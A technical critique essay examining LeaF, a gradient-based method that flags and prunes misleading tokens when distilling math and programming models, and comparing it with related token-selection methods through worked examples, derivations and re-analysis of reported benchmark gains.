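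A score for a fixed model *can* therefore be confounded if it comes from comparing naturally occurring prompts. Suppose only "rotten" causes the student to fail, but "rotten" and "smaller" often appear together. The student's failures will then correlate with "smaller" too. LeaF doesn't use such correlations. A gradient holds the rest of the prompt fixed, and a deletion test changes only the deleted tokens. Neither is confounded, though both can mislead for practical reasons, such as broken grammar.

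The model's own working comes closer to the usual confounding problem. Suppose the student writes early in a solution that it will subtract the small kiwis. That step may lead it to write "unfortunately" in the next sentence and 185 at the end. Over many sampled solutions, "unfortunately" will correlate with the wrong answer, even if deleting it would not change the answer. Even here, the common cause is visible in the text, so the experimenter can hold it fixed.

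Confounding in text is a serious problem when the question is about the world that the text describes. *Using Text-Based Causal Inference to Disentangle Factors Influencing Online Review Ratings* (Li, Culotta and Mattei, 2026) studies what drives the ratings of American schools, including how much bullying lowers them, using 677,210 reviews of 83,795 schools. The researchers treat a mention of bullying as a sign that the school has a bullying problem. But a school with bullying may also have a poor administration, which lowers its rating too. The researchers can't set the amount of bullying, and deleting the word from a review wouldn't make the school safer. They therefore use the reviews that don't mention bullying as a stand-in for the school's other attributes, and adjust for those.

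They also test the procedure by planting a confounder. They insert sentences about academic difficulties into the reviews of some schools, and sample the schools so that these sentences correlate with mentions of bullying to a chosen degree. As the correlation increases, their model gets better at predicting mentions of bullying from the other text, with accuracy rising from about 62% to 83%. A claim about confounding requires this kind of evidence, which comes from comparing thousands of schools and couldn't be obtained by deleting words from one review at a time.

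### A spurious cue in the training corpus

The causal language fits LeaF best as a description of the training corpus. Guo and colleagues attribute the student's failures to spurious correlations in its training data, which is quite plausible. Many mathematics problems come from templates, such as a chapter's standard exercise or a program that fills in names and numbers. Like the subtraction chapter, a template can produce both a phrase and a typical kind of answer, and the student may learn the phrase as a cue for that kind of answer.

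Even then, the confounder is the template. The phrase is one of the two things the template connects, so "spurious cue" would be a better name for it. Once the student has learned the cue, the phrase does have a causal effect on the student's output, even if the connection is spurious in the corpus.

Researchers disagree about what makes a textual feature spurious. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes the strict view that in tasks that require understanding language, no single word should be informative about the answer by itself, so any such correlation in a dataset is spurious. Size remarks in the invented workbook fail this statistical test. Of the 75 problems with a size remark, 76% need subtraction, compared with 37.5% of all problems. The gap is almost seven standard errors, too large to be chance. But "gives away" would probably fail the same test, and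 a student who ignored those words would get many problems wrong.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish two kinds of spurious features in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*. Some, such as punctuation in a film review, are irrelevant to the answer, and a good model should ignore them. Others, such as negation, matter in a way that depends on context, and even an ideal model has to use them. The phrase "but five of them" in Oliver's problem is the second kind, because the model should subtract the five kiwis if they are rotten but not if they are small. A student that learned to ignore the phrase would get Oliver's total right but would fail to subtract rotten kiwis.

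Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, require that a model's prediction stay the same when an irrelevant part of the input changes. This requirement describes LeaF's goal for its student better than confounding does, because it applies regardless of where the phrase came from. But they show that the right way to train a model to meet it depends on the causal structure of the data, including whether the text determines the label or the label determines the text.

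To show that a flagged phrase is a spurious cue in the corpus, one would need to find that it correlates with a kind of answer across many problems and that the correlation disappears when the templates vary. In the workbook, the correlation disappears within each chapter, and it should also disappear in new problems whose writers choose the chapter and the remark independently. Showing that the student learned the cue *from* this corpus would also require a training experiment.

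LeaF collects none of this evidence. Guo and colleagues describe their detection step as "based on causal relationships in the training corpus", but equations 2 to 5 are applied to one problem at a time and don't include how often a word occurs with an answer. LeaF could flag "smaller" even if the word appeared in only one problem in the corpus and so couldn't be meaningfully correlated with anything.

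Counting the flagged words afterwards wouldn't be enough, because LeaF only analyzes problems the student fails. Selecting on failure can create correlations that don't exist in the corpus. Suppose size remarks and hard multiplications are unrelated, and the student fails exactly when a problem contains at least one of them. Among its failures, every problem without a hard multiplication has a size remark, so the two will look negatively related. The count would have to include the problems the student solves.

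### A claimed proof for image tokens

In *CausalPrune*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim to prove that gradient scores do suffer from confounding, even in a fixed model. Their method is for models that answer questions about pictures. These models turn a picture into hundreds of visual tokens, each representing a small patch, and the method drops most of them to save computation. It aims to keep the model's answers the same, whereas LeaF deletes tokens to change the answers.

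Their motivating example is a picture of a red car on a beach, paired with a question about the car's colour. Cars and beaches often appear together in the training data, so a score based on correlations may rank the beach patches highly even though they are irrelevant to the question.

They define the causal importance of a visual token $v_i$, written $\text{CTIS}(v_i)$, as the size of the change in the model's expected output when someone replaces the token with a mask. They compare it with a gradient score, which multiplies the gradient by the embedding entry by entry and takes the length of the result. According to their appendix, the average gradient score is

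$$\text{CTIS}(v_i) + \sum_{k \neq i} r_{ik}\, b_{ik}\, \text{CTIS}(v_k),$$

where $r_{ik}$ is the correlation between the gradients of the two tokens, and $b_{ik}$ is the covariance of the tokens themselves divided by the variance of $v_i$. The sum is the supposed confounding bias, in which a beach patch gets credit for the effect of the car patches that it correlates with.

The theory rests on three assumptions:

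- The loss is smooth, with limited curvature.
- The data are faithful to the causal graph.
- The words of the question satisfy the backdoor condition for every visual token, so that adjusting for them removes the confounding.

The backdoor assumption fails in the paper's own graph. The path that needs blocking goes from $v_i$ back to the shared properties of the picture, then through another visual token $v_k$ to the output. The words of the question aren't on this path, so holding them fixed doesn't block it. Zheng and colleagues also assume that the words are independent of those shared properties. Holding the other visual tokens fixed would block the path, as Janzing and colleagues explain for a similar graph, but a gradient already holds them fixed.

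The bias formula depends on a step that Zheng and colleagues state without deriving. They write the gradient for $v_i$ as a causal part, plus the gradients of the other tokens multiplied by regression coefficients, plus noise that averages to zero. A small example contradicts this. Let the loss be $v_1$, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be single numbers that are equal in every picture. The loss doesn't depend on $v_2$, so the gradient for $v_2$ and its causal part are both 0. The regression coefficient and the gradient for $v_1$ are both 1, so the formula gives $v_2$ an average gradient of 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 instead of 0. Correlations between patches can affect the weights during training, but they add nothing to the derivative for a particular picture once the weights are fixed.

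The paper's results also conflict with each other. One theorem bounds the gap between the *uncorrected* gradient score and the causal effect, and the bound is zero when the loss has no curvature, so there can be no confounding bias in an example like this one. According to another theorem, the corrected score converges to the causal effect as the calibration data grow, apart from an error due to curvature. But its proof adds the true value of the correction back in without justification. Without that term, the score converges to the causal effect *minus* the correction.

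So the objection to LeaF's terminology also applies to CausalPrune. An experimenter can hold the model and the picture fixed, replace any visual token, and check whether the answer changes. If masking the beach changes the answer, the beach patches have a real effect on this model, perhaps because of a spurious correlation in its training data. If masking them changes nothing, a large gradient score for those patches is an error, probably because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while masking replaces the whole token.

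CausalPrune does seem to work as a way to save computation. When it keeps 128 of the 576 visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, the model averages 63.2 over ten benchmarks, compared with 63.4 when it uses all the tokens. Leaving out the backdoor correction lowers the average to 62.5, and using the gradient score alone lowers it to 62.0. The table has no error margins, so the 0.7-point gain from the correction may be partly noise. If the gain is real, it might come from lowering the scores of visual tokens that vary together with the question's words, since some of those tokens could be redundant.

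## Does disagreement with the teacher show that a token misleads?

LeaF flags tokens by comparing the student's gradients with those of a stronger model, the teacher. It needs the teacher because the student's own gradients can be just as large for helpful words as for harmful ones. LeaF assumes that a model that solved the problem must have relied on the words that matter. Under that assumption, a word with a small teacher gradient doesn't matter, and a student with a large gradient for that word is making a mistake.

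This is a sensible guess for "smaller" in Oliver's problem, but it assumes that every problem has a single set of words that matter and that the teacher's gradients reveal it.

### When the teacher's success is a poor guide

The teacher may solve the problem by a different method from the student's. Suppose a problem gives a train's speed (60 km/h), departure time (2:15), arrival time (5:05) and journey time (170 minutes), and asks for the distance. The teacher uses the 170 minutes. The student subtracts the departure time from the arrival time, makes a mistake, and gets the distance wrong. LeaF could then flag the two clock times, and they would probably pass the deletion test, because without them the student has to use the 170 minutes, which is easier. But the student's mistake was an arithmetic error in a valid method, so the clock times didn't mislead it, and training on the shortened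 problem won't teach it to subtract times.

*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) similarly criticizes distillation in general for discouraging valid student solutions that differ from the teacher's preferred approach.

The teacher may also have memorized the problem. Numina-CoT is public, and some of its grade-school problems date from 2021. If the teacher recognizes Oliver's problem from the opening words and recalls the answer, a slight change to "twice" will hardly affect its loss. The student has to work out the answer, so the same change affects its loss much more, and LeaF may flag a word that the problem needs. The deletion test is also weaker, since the teacher may still answer 190 without "twice". Only the student's answer of 146 would then cause LeaF to reject the deletion. One could test for memorization by changing the names and numbers in a sample of problems and recomputing the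 teacher's gradients. If the teacher had relied on memory, its gradients on the informative words should rise.

A bias that both models share is harder to detect, because equation 4 subtracts one model's values from the other's. LeaF's filter guarantees that the teacher answered correctly, but the distractor may still have strongly affected it. If "smaller" has a rescaled gradient of 0.9 in the teacher and 1 in the student, the difference is only −0.1, and other words may well score lower. This is a realistic worry, because Qu and Gomes found failures on problems like Oliver's in Llama-3.3-70B, LeaF's teacher. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for written solutions, where the student writes a wrong solution and the teacher also gives it a high probability.

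LeaF pairs each student with a teacher from the same model family, which makes shared biases more likely. Models from one developer probably share much of their training data, and a student that has already learned from its teacher's outputs may have picked up the teacher's biases from them.

Using a teacher from another family would be a good test, but it requires aligning the two models' tokens. Equation 4 compares the models token by token, so both have to split the text in the same way. If one model has "smaller" as a single token and the other splits it into "small" and "er", one option is to combine the gradients within each word. Adding them up favors words with more tokens, unlike taking the largest, so the choice can affect which words LeaF flags.

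Guo and colleagues list the need for an advanced teacher as a limitation and hope that models will learn to refine their own attention. They also tried a perplexity-based score, which needs no teacher but worked less well. LENS uses a reference model instead.

### What a confident teacher's gradient measures

A teacher that is sure of its answer has small gradients on every word, including the words it needs. To see why, start at the model's output. For each possible next token $k$, the model computes a number $z_k$, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the correct next token is $y$, the loss is

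$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Now differentiate with respect to $z_k$. The term $-z_y$ gives −1 if $k$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise, and the logarithm gives $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$. So

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k,$$

where the target $t_k$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The chain rule then gives the input gradient for token $i$ of the prompt:

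$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e_i} = \sum_k (p_k - t_k)\, \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial e_i}.$$

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token's entry in $p_k - t_k$ is −0.5 and the other entries add up to 0.5. At a probability of 0.99, these numbers shrink to −0.01 and 0.01. At a probability of 1, every entry is zero, and so is the gradient of every word in the prompt.

LeaF's first rescaling, Equation 3, then stretches whatever gradients remain to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the teacher's gradients on "Sunday", "twice", "Friday", "smaller" and "total" are 0.0010, 0.0014, 0.0012, 0.0011 and 0.0010. The rescaled values are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Gradients a thousand times larger would give the same values, so we can't tell from the rescaled values whether any word made much difference to the teacher.

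For a single next token, this stretching can actually be useful. Let $r_k$ be the share of the remaining probability that goes to the wrong token $k$, with $r_y = 0$. Then

$$p_k - t_k = (1 - p_y)(r_k - t_k).$$

The factor $1 - p_y$ is the same for every word of the prompt, so it cancels in equation 3, leaving how each word shifts probability between the correct token and its most likely alternatives. But when the teacher is very confident, those alternatives may just be other ways of formatting the same answer, in which case we can learn little about its reasoning from its gradients.

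The factor doesn't cancel when the loss covers a whole solution, because each token has its own factor. The teacher's gradient then mostly reflects the places where the teacher is unsure, which may be choices of phrasing, while the student's mostly reflects the steps the student gets wrong.

In a simplified example, the solution has two tokens: the opening word "So", which depends only on "total", and the number 88, which depends only on "twice". The student's logits depend on "total" and "twice" exactly as much as the teacher's do. Both models give "So" a probability of 0.7, but the teacher gives 88 a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.1.

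| | Sunday | twice | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's gradient | 0 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Student's gradient | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Teacher, rescaled | 0 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Student, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.97 | 0.67 |
| Score | 0.59 | 0 | 1 |

LeaF flags "twice", although solving the problem requires it and both models use it the same way. The teacher has a small gradient on "twice" because it predicts the step that uses the word with near certainty. The deletion test should reject this flag. But since the scores are relative, a very low score for "twice" can push a real distractor above the threshold, so LeaF never tests it.

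This assumes that LeaF computes the loss on the correct solution, which is the reading of equation 2 that best suits the method's purpose. A possible remedy is to differentiate the gap between the logits of the correct token and the token the student wrote instead. This removes the factor $1 - p_y$ and restricts the comparison to the step where the student went wrong.

### Disagreement as something to learn

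Several other methods use a second model to judge the output tokens a student is trained on. They compare probabilities instead of input gradients, so they give only indirect evidence about LeaF. But like LeaF, they single out tokens because two models disagree, and experiments with some of them have tested what the disagreement means.

Disagreement between student and teacher tends to be concentrated at a few positions. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the two preferred different next tokens at only 13.93% of positions, and the fifth of positions with the largest divergence made up 94% of the loss. According to the paper, these are not necessarily the positions where a correction would help.

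Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, treated disagreement as a sign that a token is worth learning. They first trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of carefully selected mathematical text. They then scored each token $x_i$ of a larger collection by its *excess loss*, the loss of the model in training minus the loss of the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta(x_i) = \mathcal{L}_\theta(x_i) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(x_i).$$

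If the reference gives "88" a probability of 0.5 and the model in training gives it 0.05, the excess loss is log 10, or about 2.3. The name "Oliver" might get 0.001 from both, because nothing before it reveals what the character is called. Its loss is high but its excess loss is zero. The difference matters because 11% of tokens kept a high loss throughout ordinary training, and Lin and colleagues suspect that many of them are inherently unpredictable.

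They trained only on the 60 or 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss and left the others in the text as context. A model with 1.1 billion weights averaged 38.1% accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same collection. A model with seven billion weights averaged 66.2%, compared with 55.8%. Excess loss favors text like the selected data the reference model was trained on, and this may account for some of the gain, so the result doesn't show that disagreement with just any model is useful.

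DEAR (Decision-Evidence Aware Reasoning Distillation) applies a similar idea to *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own solutions and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. *Finding the Evidence* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of tokens worth training on. At *decision tokens*, the student is unsure how to continue. DEAR finds them using the entropy $-\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$, which is high when the student spreads its probability over many tokens. At *evidence tokens*, the student confidently writes a wrong intermediate result. In Oliver's case, "subtract" might be a decision token, and the 83 in "88 − 5 = 83" might be an evidence token.

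Confident mistakes have low entropy, so DEAR looks for them with a second score:

$$s_j = \hat a_j \,(1 + \hat \delta_j).$$

Here $\hat a_j$ measures how closely the student's internal state at token $j$ resembles its state at the most similar decision token, and $\hat \delta_j$ is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the token. DEAR rescales both to the range 0 to 1. It includes the factor $\hat a_j$ because disagreement can also come from style or from errors that accumulate over the solution.

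Xiao and colleagues tested this by changing how DEAR picks the evidence tokens. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks for a student with 1.5 billion weights and a teacher with 14 billion:

| Training | Average accuracy in % |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 18.33 |
| Decision tokens, and evidence chosen by disagreement alone | 19.36 |
| Decision tokens, and evidence chosen by similarity alone | 19.65 |
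| DEAR | 20.07 |

With two other pairs of models, DEAR also beat training on all tokens, by 0.5 and 1.6 points. The claim that disagreement alone picks up too much noise has weaker support. Most of the 0.7-point gap between disagreement alone and the full method comes from the 2024 AIME, where they scored 1.67% and 4.58%, or 4 and 11 correct answers out of 240 attempts.

### Disagreement and wrong answers

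None of this shows whether a token on which the models disagree causes a wrong answer. One can measure that without a second model, by sampling many of the student's continuations from each point in a failed solution. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, did this for 200 wrong solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, sampling 64 continuations after each token. They call a token *critical* if it is the first one after which no continuation succeeds and fewer than 5% succeed from any later point. All but one of the solutions had a critical token. In one solution, that token was "owed", and replacing it with "paid" would have made a correct answer much more likely.

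When the model had to choose another token because the critical one was banned, about 30% of its continuations were correct. Some improvement follows from the definition of a critical token, which requires that at least one continuation from the preceding token succeeded. A fairer baseline would be fresh attempts from the same point without the ban. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* uses such a baseline to test whether inserting the teacher's token turns a failed solution into a correct one.

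In 65% of the solutions to grade-school problems and 87% of the solutions to harder ones, the critical token was not the one a human reader had marked as the error. In the grade-school set, 32 of the 100 critical tokens came after the marked error, so in those cases the model could still recover for a while after its mistake.

Sampling 64 continuations from every token takes a lot of computation, so Lin and colleagues estimate which tokens are critical by comparing two models. They train one copy of the model on correct solutions and another on wrong ones, with probabilities $P^p$ and $P^n$, and compute

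$$\log s_t = (1 + \beta) \log P^p(y_t) - \beta \log P^n(y_t) - \log Z,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the contrast and $Z$ makes the scores add up to 1 over the vocabulary. A low score marks a suspect. Their training method, cDPO, penalizes these tokens when it teaches a model to prefer correct solutions to wrong ones. They report that it beat other methods of this kind on both sets of problems.

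A low score doesn't always mean that the two models disagree. With $\beta = 1$ and $Z$ left out, a token with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 scores $0.1^2 / 0.4 = 0.025$. A token to which both models give 0.025 gets the same score, just because it is rare. Still, this comparison has an advantage over LeaF's because one of the two models has learned from known failures, which ties their disagreement to wrong answers. LeaF's teacher and student can differ for reasons unrelated to the error.

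GIFT also brings in information about success. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, combine reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, with guidance from a teacher. The teacher is the same model after it has seen extra information, such as a reference solution. At each token, GIFT compares two gradients with respect to the student's logits. Leaving out some weighting factors, they are

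$$r = A\,(p - e_u), \qquad d = p - q,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, $e_u$ is 1 for the token the student wrote and 0 for the rest, and $A$ is positive if the solution did better than the student's other attempts and negative if it did worse. The second formula is again predicted probability minus target, with the teacher's probabilities as the target.

GIFT splits $d$ into a part $a$ along $r$ and a perpendicular part of length $b$. If $a$ is negative, the teacher's guidance conflicts with the reward, and the token's score is $a$. Otherwise its score is $b$. Tokens without a reward gradient score 0. As training goes on, GIFT applies the teacher's guidance to fewer and fewer tokens, dropping those with the lowest scores first.

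Suppose the student gives "minus" a probability of 0.5, "plus" 0.4 and "and" 0.1. It writes "minus" and its final answer is wrong, so we set $A = -1$. One teacher gives the three words probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0 and 0.1. Both teachers disagree with the student by the same amount, since the length of $d$ is 0.57 for each. But $a$ is 0.56 for the teacher that favors "plus" and −0.56 for the other. The size of a disagreement therefore doesn't show whether following the teacher would help.

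GIFT had the highest average on three competition benchmarks for all three sizes of Qwen3 that Li and colleagues tested, by 0.4 to 1.1 points over the next-best method. They also compared different ways of choosing tokens with the eight-billion-weight model:

| Tokens that get the teacher's guidance (accuracy in %) | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.96 | 76.11 | 66.39 | 77.49 |
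| Random | 89.66 | 75.28 | 66.67 | 77.20 |
| Highest entropy and disagreement | 89.36 | 75.28 | 66.11 | 76.92 |
| GIFT | 89.66 | 76.11 | 71.11 | 78.96 |

Choosing tokens by entropy and disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. GIFT's whole advantage over using all tokens comes from the 2025 AIME, where it produced 17 more correct answers in 360 attempts, so GIFT's criterion also needs more testing.

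A conflict with the reward doesn't prove harm either. Suppose the student correctly writes that Oliver picked 88 kiwis on Sunday, then subtracts five and gets the final answer wrong. Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of every token in that solution, including the 88. If the teacher gives 88 a higher probability than the student does, it conflicts with the reward, and GIFT gives its correct guidance on that token the lowest priority.

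The teacher's judgment can also get worse when it reads the student's mistakes. *DuoOPD* (2026) notes that a wrong beginning can bias the teacher's scores even when the teacher solves the problem on its own. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) concludes that solving problems from scratch doesn't establish that a teacher can guide a student's reasoning, and *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (2026) argues that disagreement is more informative in some parts of a solution than in others. A filter like LeaF's, which only checks that the teacher can solve the original problem, would not be enough to show that the teacher can judge text containing the student's mistakes.

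### Disagreement over style

Many disagreements probably have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that a teacher may give higher probability to a different phrasing, a more productive line of reasoning or another solution, and that the probabilities alone don't show which. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports that teacher and student disagree more at positions related to style than at mathematical ones.

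Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, studied disagreements that persist through training. They distilled a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model into one with four billion weights. For each token $x_t$ that the student wrote, they measured

$$\ell_t = \log \frac{p_S(x_t)}{p_T(x_t)},$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give the token, based on the text before it. They then ranked the words and symbols of the vocabulary by average $\ell_t$ times number of occurrences. The ones that kept a high loss in similar contexts, before and after training, are the "Rock Tokens". They make up about 18% of a typical solution, and the top hundred account for about 60% of the total divergence.

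Most of the frequent tokens on which the student and teacher disagree concern layout and phrasing. They include formula marks, line breaks and words like "So" and "Wait", but also all ten digits. Their typical divergence is modest and hardly changed between an early and a late stage of training, going from 0.21 to 0.19. For rarer tokens with a high divergence, it fell from 2.02 to 0.85. So the student did learn from the largest disagreements, which fits the idea behind *Rho-1*.

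Jiang and colleagues ran a *knockout test* to find out whether Rock Tokens matter for the answer. For each of 200 candidate tokens, they stopped the trained student from ever writing that token and measured the student's accuracy. They also suppressed neighboring candidates together. They counted a token as useful if suppressing it lowered accuracy by at least one point and the drop was statistically significant, and as harmful if suppressing it raised accuracy by the same standard.

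| | Useful | Neutral | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 7 (3.5%) | 193 (96.5%) | 0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 3 (1.5%) | 197 (98.5%) | 0 |

This evidence against treating persistent disagreement as harm is weaker than it first appears. With 200 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about ten significant results per benchmark, and no single token remains significant after a correction for this. Jiang and colleagues rely instead on the fact that all ten of their significant results are drops in accuracy, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if drops and rises were equally likely. But drops may be more likely, since banning any word takes an option away from the model. Banning equally common words that aren't Rock Tokens would show how much of the pattern comes from losing an option.

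The neutral results are harder to believe. According to the paper's appendix, the candidates include every digit, yet no digit is among the seven useful tokens for mathematics. A student that can't write "1" can't write 190, so it should fail many mathematics problems. Either the ban didn't work as described or the list of tested tokens differs from the one in the appendix. For words like "So", the result is plausible, but it may only mean the student wrote "Thus" instead.

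Jiang and colleagues also tested the effect on training directly by leaving Rock Tokens and the text around them out of the loss. Students trained this way did somewhat worse on competition problems than students trained on everything, but much better than students trained with random stretches of similar length and word frequency left out instead. Students therefore seem to learn less from Rock Tokens than from other tokens, but they still learn something. Leaving Rock Tokens out also sped up training, by a factor the paper gives as 1.7 in one place and 1.4 in another.

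Disagreements over style may affect LeaF too, if its loss covers whole solutions. Even a strong teacher often gives similar probabilities to starting a sentence with "So" or "Then", and those are the positions where its gradients don't vanish. A word in the problem could therefore get a large teacher gradient because it influences the phrasing of the solution. Computing the loss only on the solution's numbers and operations would reduce this effect.

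## Does training on the pruned problems help, and is the gradient the reason?

LeaF's second stage trains the student on the shortened problems as well as the originals, so LeaF could produce a better student even if its basis for flagging words is unsound. Guo and colleagues compare LeaF with ordinary distillation, in which a student learns from the same teacher and corpus but never sees a shortened problem.

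They trained three students: Llama 3.2 with one and three billion weights, and Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion. The mathematics tests were GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and 674 text-only problems from OlympiadBench. The programming tests were HumanEval+, LeetCode and LiveCodeBench. These are the averages over the three tests of each kind:

| Average accuracy in % | Before training | Distillation | LeaF, problems only | LeaF, problems and solutions |
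|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 1B | 24.96 | 33.03 | 34.40 | 34.71 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3B | 44.29 | 50.29 | 51.88 | 53.21 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 1.5B | 42.85 | 60.38 | 62.03 | 62.54 |
| Programming, Llama 1B | 15.39 | 17.39 | 19.76 | 19.77 |
| Programming, Llama 3B | 27.67 | 31.89 | 33.44 | 34.53 |
| Programming, Qwen 1.5B | 14.43 | 19.78 | 20.97 | 21.92 |

In mathematics, most of the improvement comes from distillation. It adds about 8 points for the smallest student, and LeaF adds another 1.7. For the Qwen student, distillation adds 17.5 points and LeaF adds 2.2. That student is a base model with no prior training in following instructions, so part of the 17.5 may come from learning to lay out an answer. In programming, LeaF accounts for a larger share of the improvement, and for the smallest student it adds slightly more than distillation does.

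### The headline gains

Guo and colleagues report average gains over distillation of 2.41 points in mathematics and 2.48 in programming. Neither version of LeaF gives these figures by itself:

| Average gain over distillation, in points | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2.41 | 2.48 |
| Better version on each test | 2.41 | 2.51 |
| Problems and solutions | 2.26 | 2.39 |
| Problems only | 1.54 | 1.71 |

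The mathematics figure matches exactly if one uses the higher-scoring version of LeaF on each test. For example, the Qwen student's OlympiadBench score would come from pruning only problems, while its GSM8K and MATH scores would come from pruning both problems and solutions. That choice requires seeing the results first, so 2.26 is the fairer figure for the full method.

The programming figure doesn't match any of the three calculations, and there is probably a misprint in the scores. Every LeetCode score for the students is a multiple of 1/180, which suggests a test of 180 problems, except the 9.94% reported for both LeaF versions of the Qwen student. Seventeen problems out of 180 would be 9.44%, and the printed averages also imply 9.44%. The calculations above use 9.44%. With 9.94%, they give 2.57, 2.44 and 1.76, which don't match either.

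### How much of the gain could be chance?

The tables give one score per student and test, without repeated training runs or error margins. We can still roughly estimate the error, because a score $p$ on $n$ problems has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

The MATH test appears to be the 500-problem MATH-500, because the untrained Llama students' scores on it, 24.20% and 42.80%, match those in an appendix that names MATH-500. A score of 35% on 500 problems has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.35 \times 0.65 / 500}$, or 2.1 points. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, which gives the smallest student's score a standard error of 1.4 points.

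Combining the three mathematics tests, and treating the two models' results as independent, gives these estimates for the version that prunes problems and solutions:

| Student | Gain in mathematics | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3B | 2.93 | 1.37 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.17 | 1.37 |
| Average of the three | 2.26 | 0.78 |

Only the three-billion-parameter student's gain is more than two standard errors from zero. The average gain is almost three standard errors from zero, so the choice of test problems probably doesn't explain all of it.

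A paired test would be more precise, since both models answer the same problems. It uses only the problems that one model solves and the other doesn't. On MATH, the smallest student solved 167 problems after distillation and 176 after LeaF. Suppose LeaF's student solved 12 problems that the other failed, and failed 3 that the other solved. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time. A split of 49 to 40 would give the same net gain of nine problems, but could easily be due to chance. Guo and colleagues could run this test on the answers they already have.

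The full version of LeaF beats distillation in 17 of the 18 combinations of student and test, and this consistency is better evidence than the size of any single difference. The exception is the smallest student on LiveCodeBench, whose accuracy was 13.74% with distillation and 12.48% with LeaF. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, the chance of 17 or more wins would be about 1 in 14,000.

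The 18 comparisons aren't independent, though, because one unlucky training run for the baseline would lower its scores on several tests at once. If each student had separate runs for mathematics and programming, there are six comparisons between training runs, and LeaF has the higher average in all six. That would happen by luck one time in 64. This is decent evidence that LeaF's training helps, but rather weaker than 17 wins in 18 independent comparisons would be.

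Some tests also account for too much of the gain. The smallest student's whole gain in programming comes from HumanEval+, where it solved 65 of 164 problems instead of 53. It also solved two more problems on LeetCode, but this is roughly offset by its loss on LiveCodeBench.

None of these estimates includes luck in training itself, such as the order in which the student sees its examples. The paper does contain a hint about how much results vary between training set-ups. The appendix that compares ways of pruning used 86,000 mathematics examples, and the main experiments used a differently described set. Both trained the same Llama students and tested them on what appears to be the same 500 problems:

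| MATH accuracy in % | Main experiments | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, distillation | 33.40 | 34.00 |
| Llama 1B, LeaF on problems only | 35.40 | 37.40 |
| Llama 3B, distillation | 49.00 | 50.00 |
| Llama 3B, LeaF on problems only | 51.80 | 54.40 |

LeaF's scores differ by 2.0 and 2.6 points between the two set-ups, about as much as LeaF gains over distillation in the main experiments. Some of this difference may be a real effect of the data, but a gain of one or two points on a single test is still weak evidence of improvement.

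### Extra examples

Even if the gain is real, the gradient may not be the cause, because LeaF also gives the student more training data. A problem with three harmful spans yields three shortened copies, each paired with the original solution. Guo and colleagues say that both methods used the same corpus, but they don't say how many shortened copies LeaF added, or whether the distilled student received as many weight updates as the LeaF student.

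Their description of the corpus makes the amounts harder to work out. They say they selected 30,000 problems from each of four sources, including GSM8K and MATH, but they give the sizes of those two as only 8,500 and 12,500 problems. They also report selecting 120,000 tasks from a programming collection called AceCode-87K. The totals might include repeated problems or the shortened copies.

The shortened copies also come from problems that the teacher solves and the student fails. These problems may be especially useful to practise on, so the student could benefit from seeing them more often, whether or not any words are removed.

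The simplest control would be to replace each shortened copy that LeaF adds with an unshortened duplicate, then train a student on the result. If that student did as well as LeaF's, deleting words would not explain the gain.

### Random words instead of flagged ones

The closest thing to such a control is an experiment that varies how LeaF chooses which tokens to mask. In the first alternative, Guo and colleagues masked the same number of tokens in each problem but picked them at random. Random masking lowered accuracy on GSM8K and OlympiadBench compared with ordinary distillation, and raised it slightly on MATH. Choosing tokens by LeaF's gradient score gave higher accuracy than random masking on all three tests.

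This appears to rule out the idea that any shortened copy would work, but the two conditions may differ in more than the choice of tokens. LeaF keeps a shortened problem only if both models still solve it, and Guo and colleagues don't say whether they applied the same filter to the randomly masked problems.

The filter could matter a great deal. If random masking removes "twice" from Oliver's problem and no deletion test rejects the altered problem, the student trains on a solution that contradicts its problem, and its accuracy may well fall. That drop would show that damaged problems are bad training material, which could be true even if the gradient were bad at finding misleading words.

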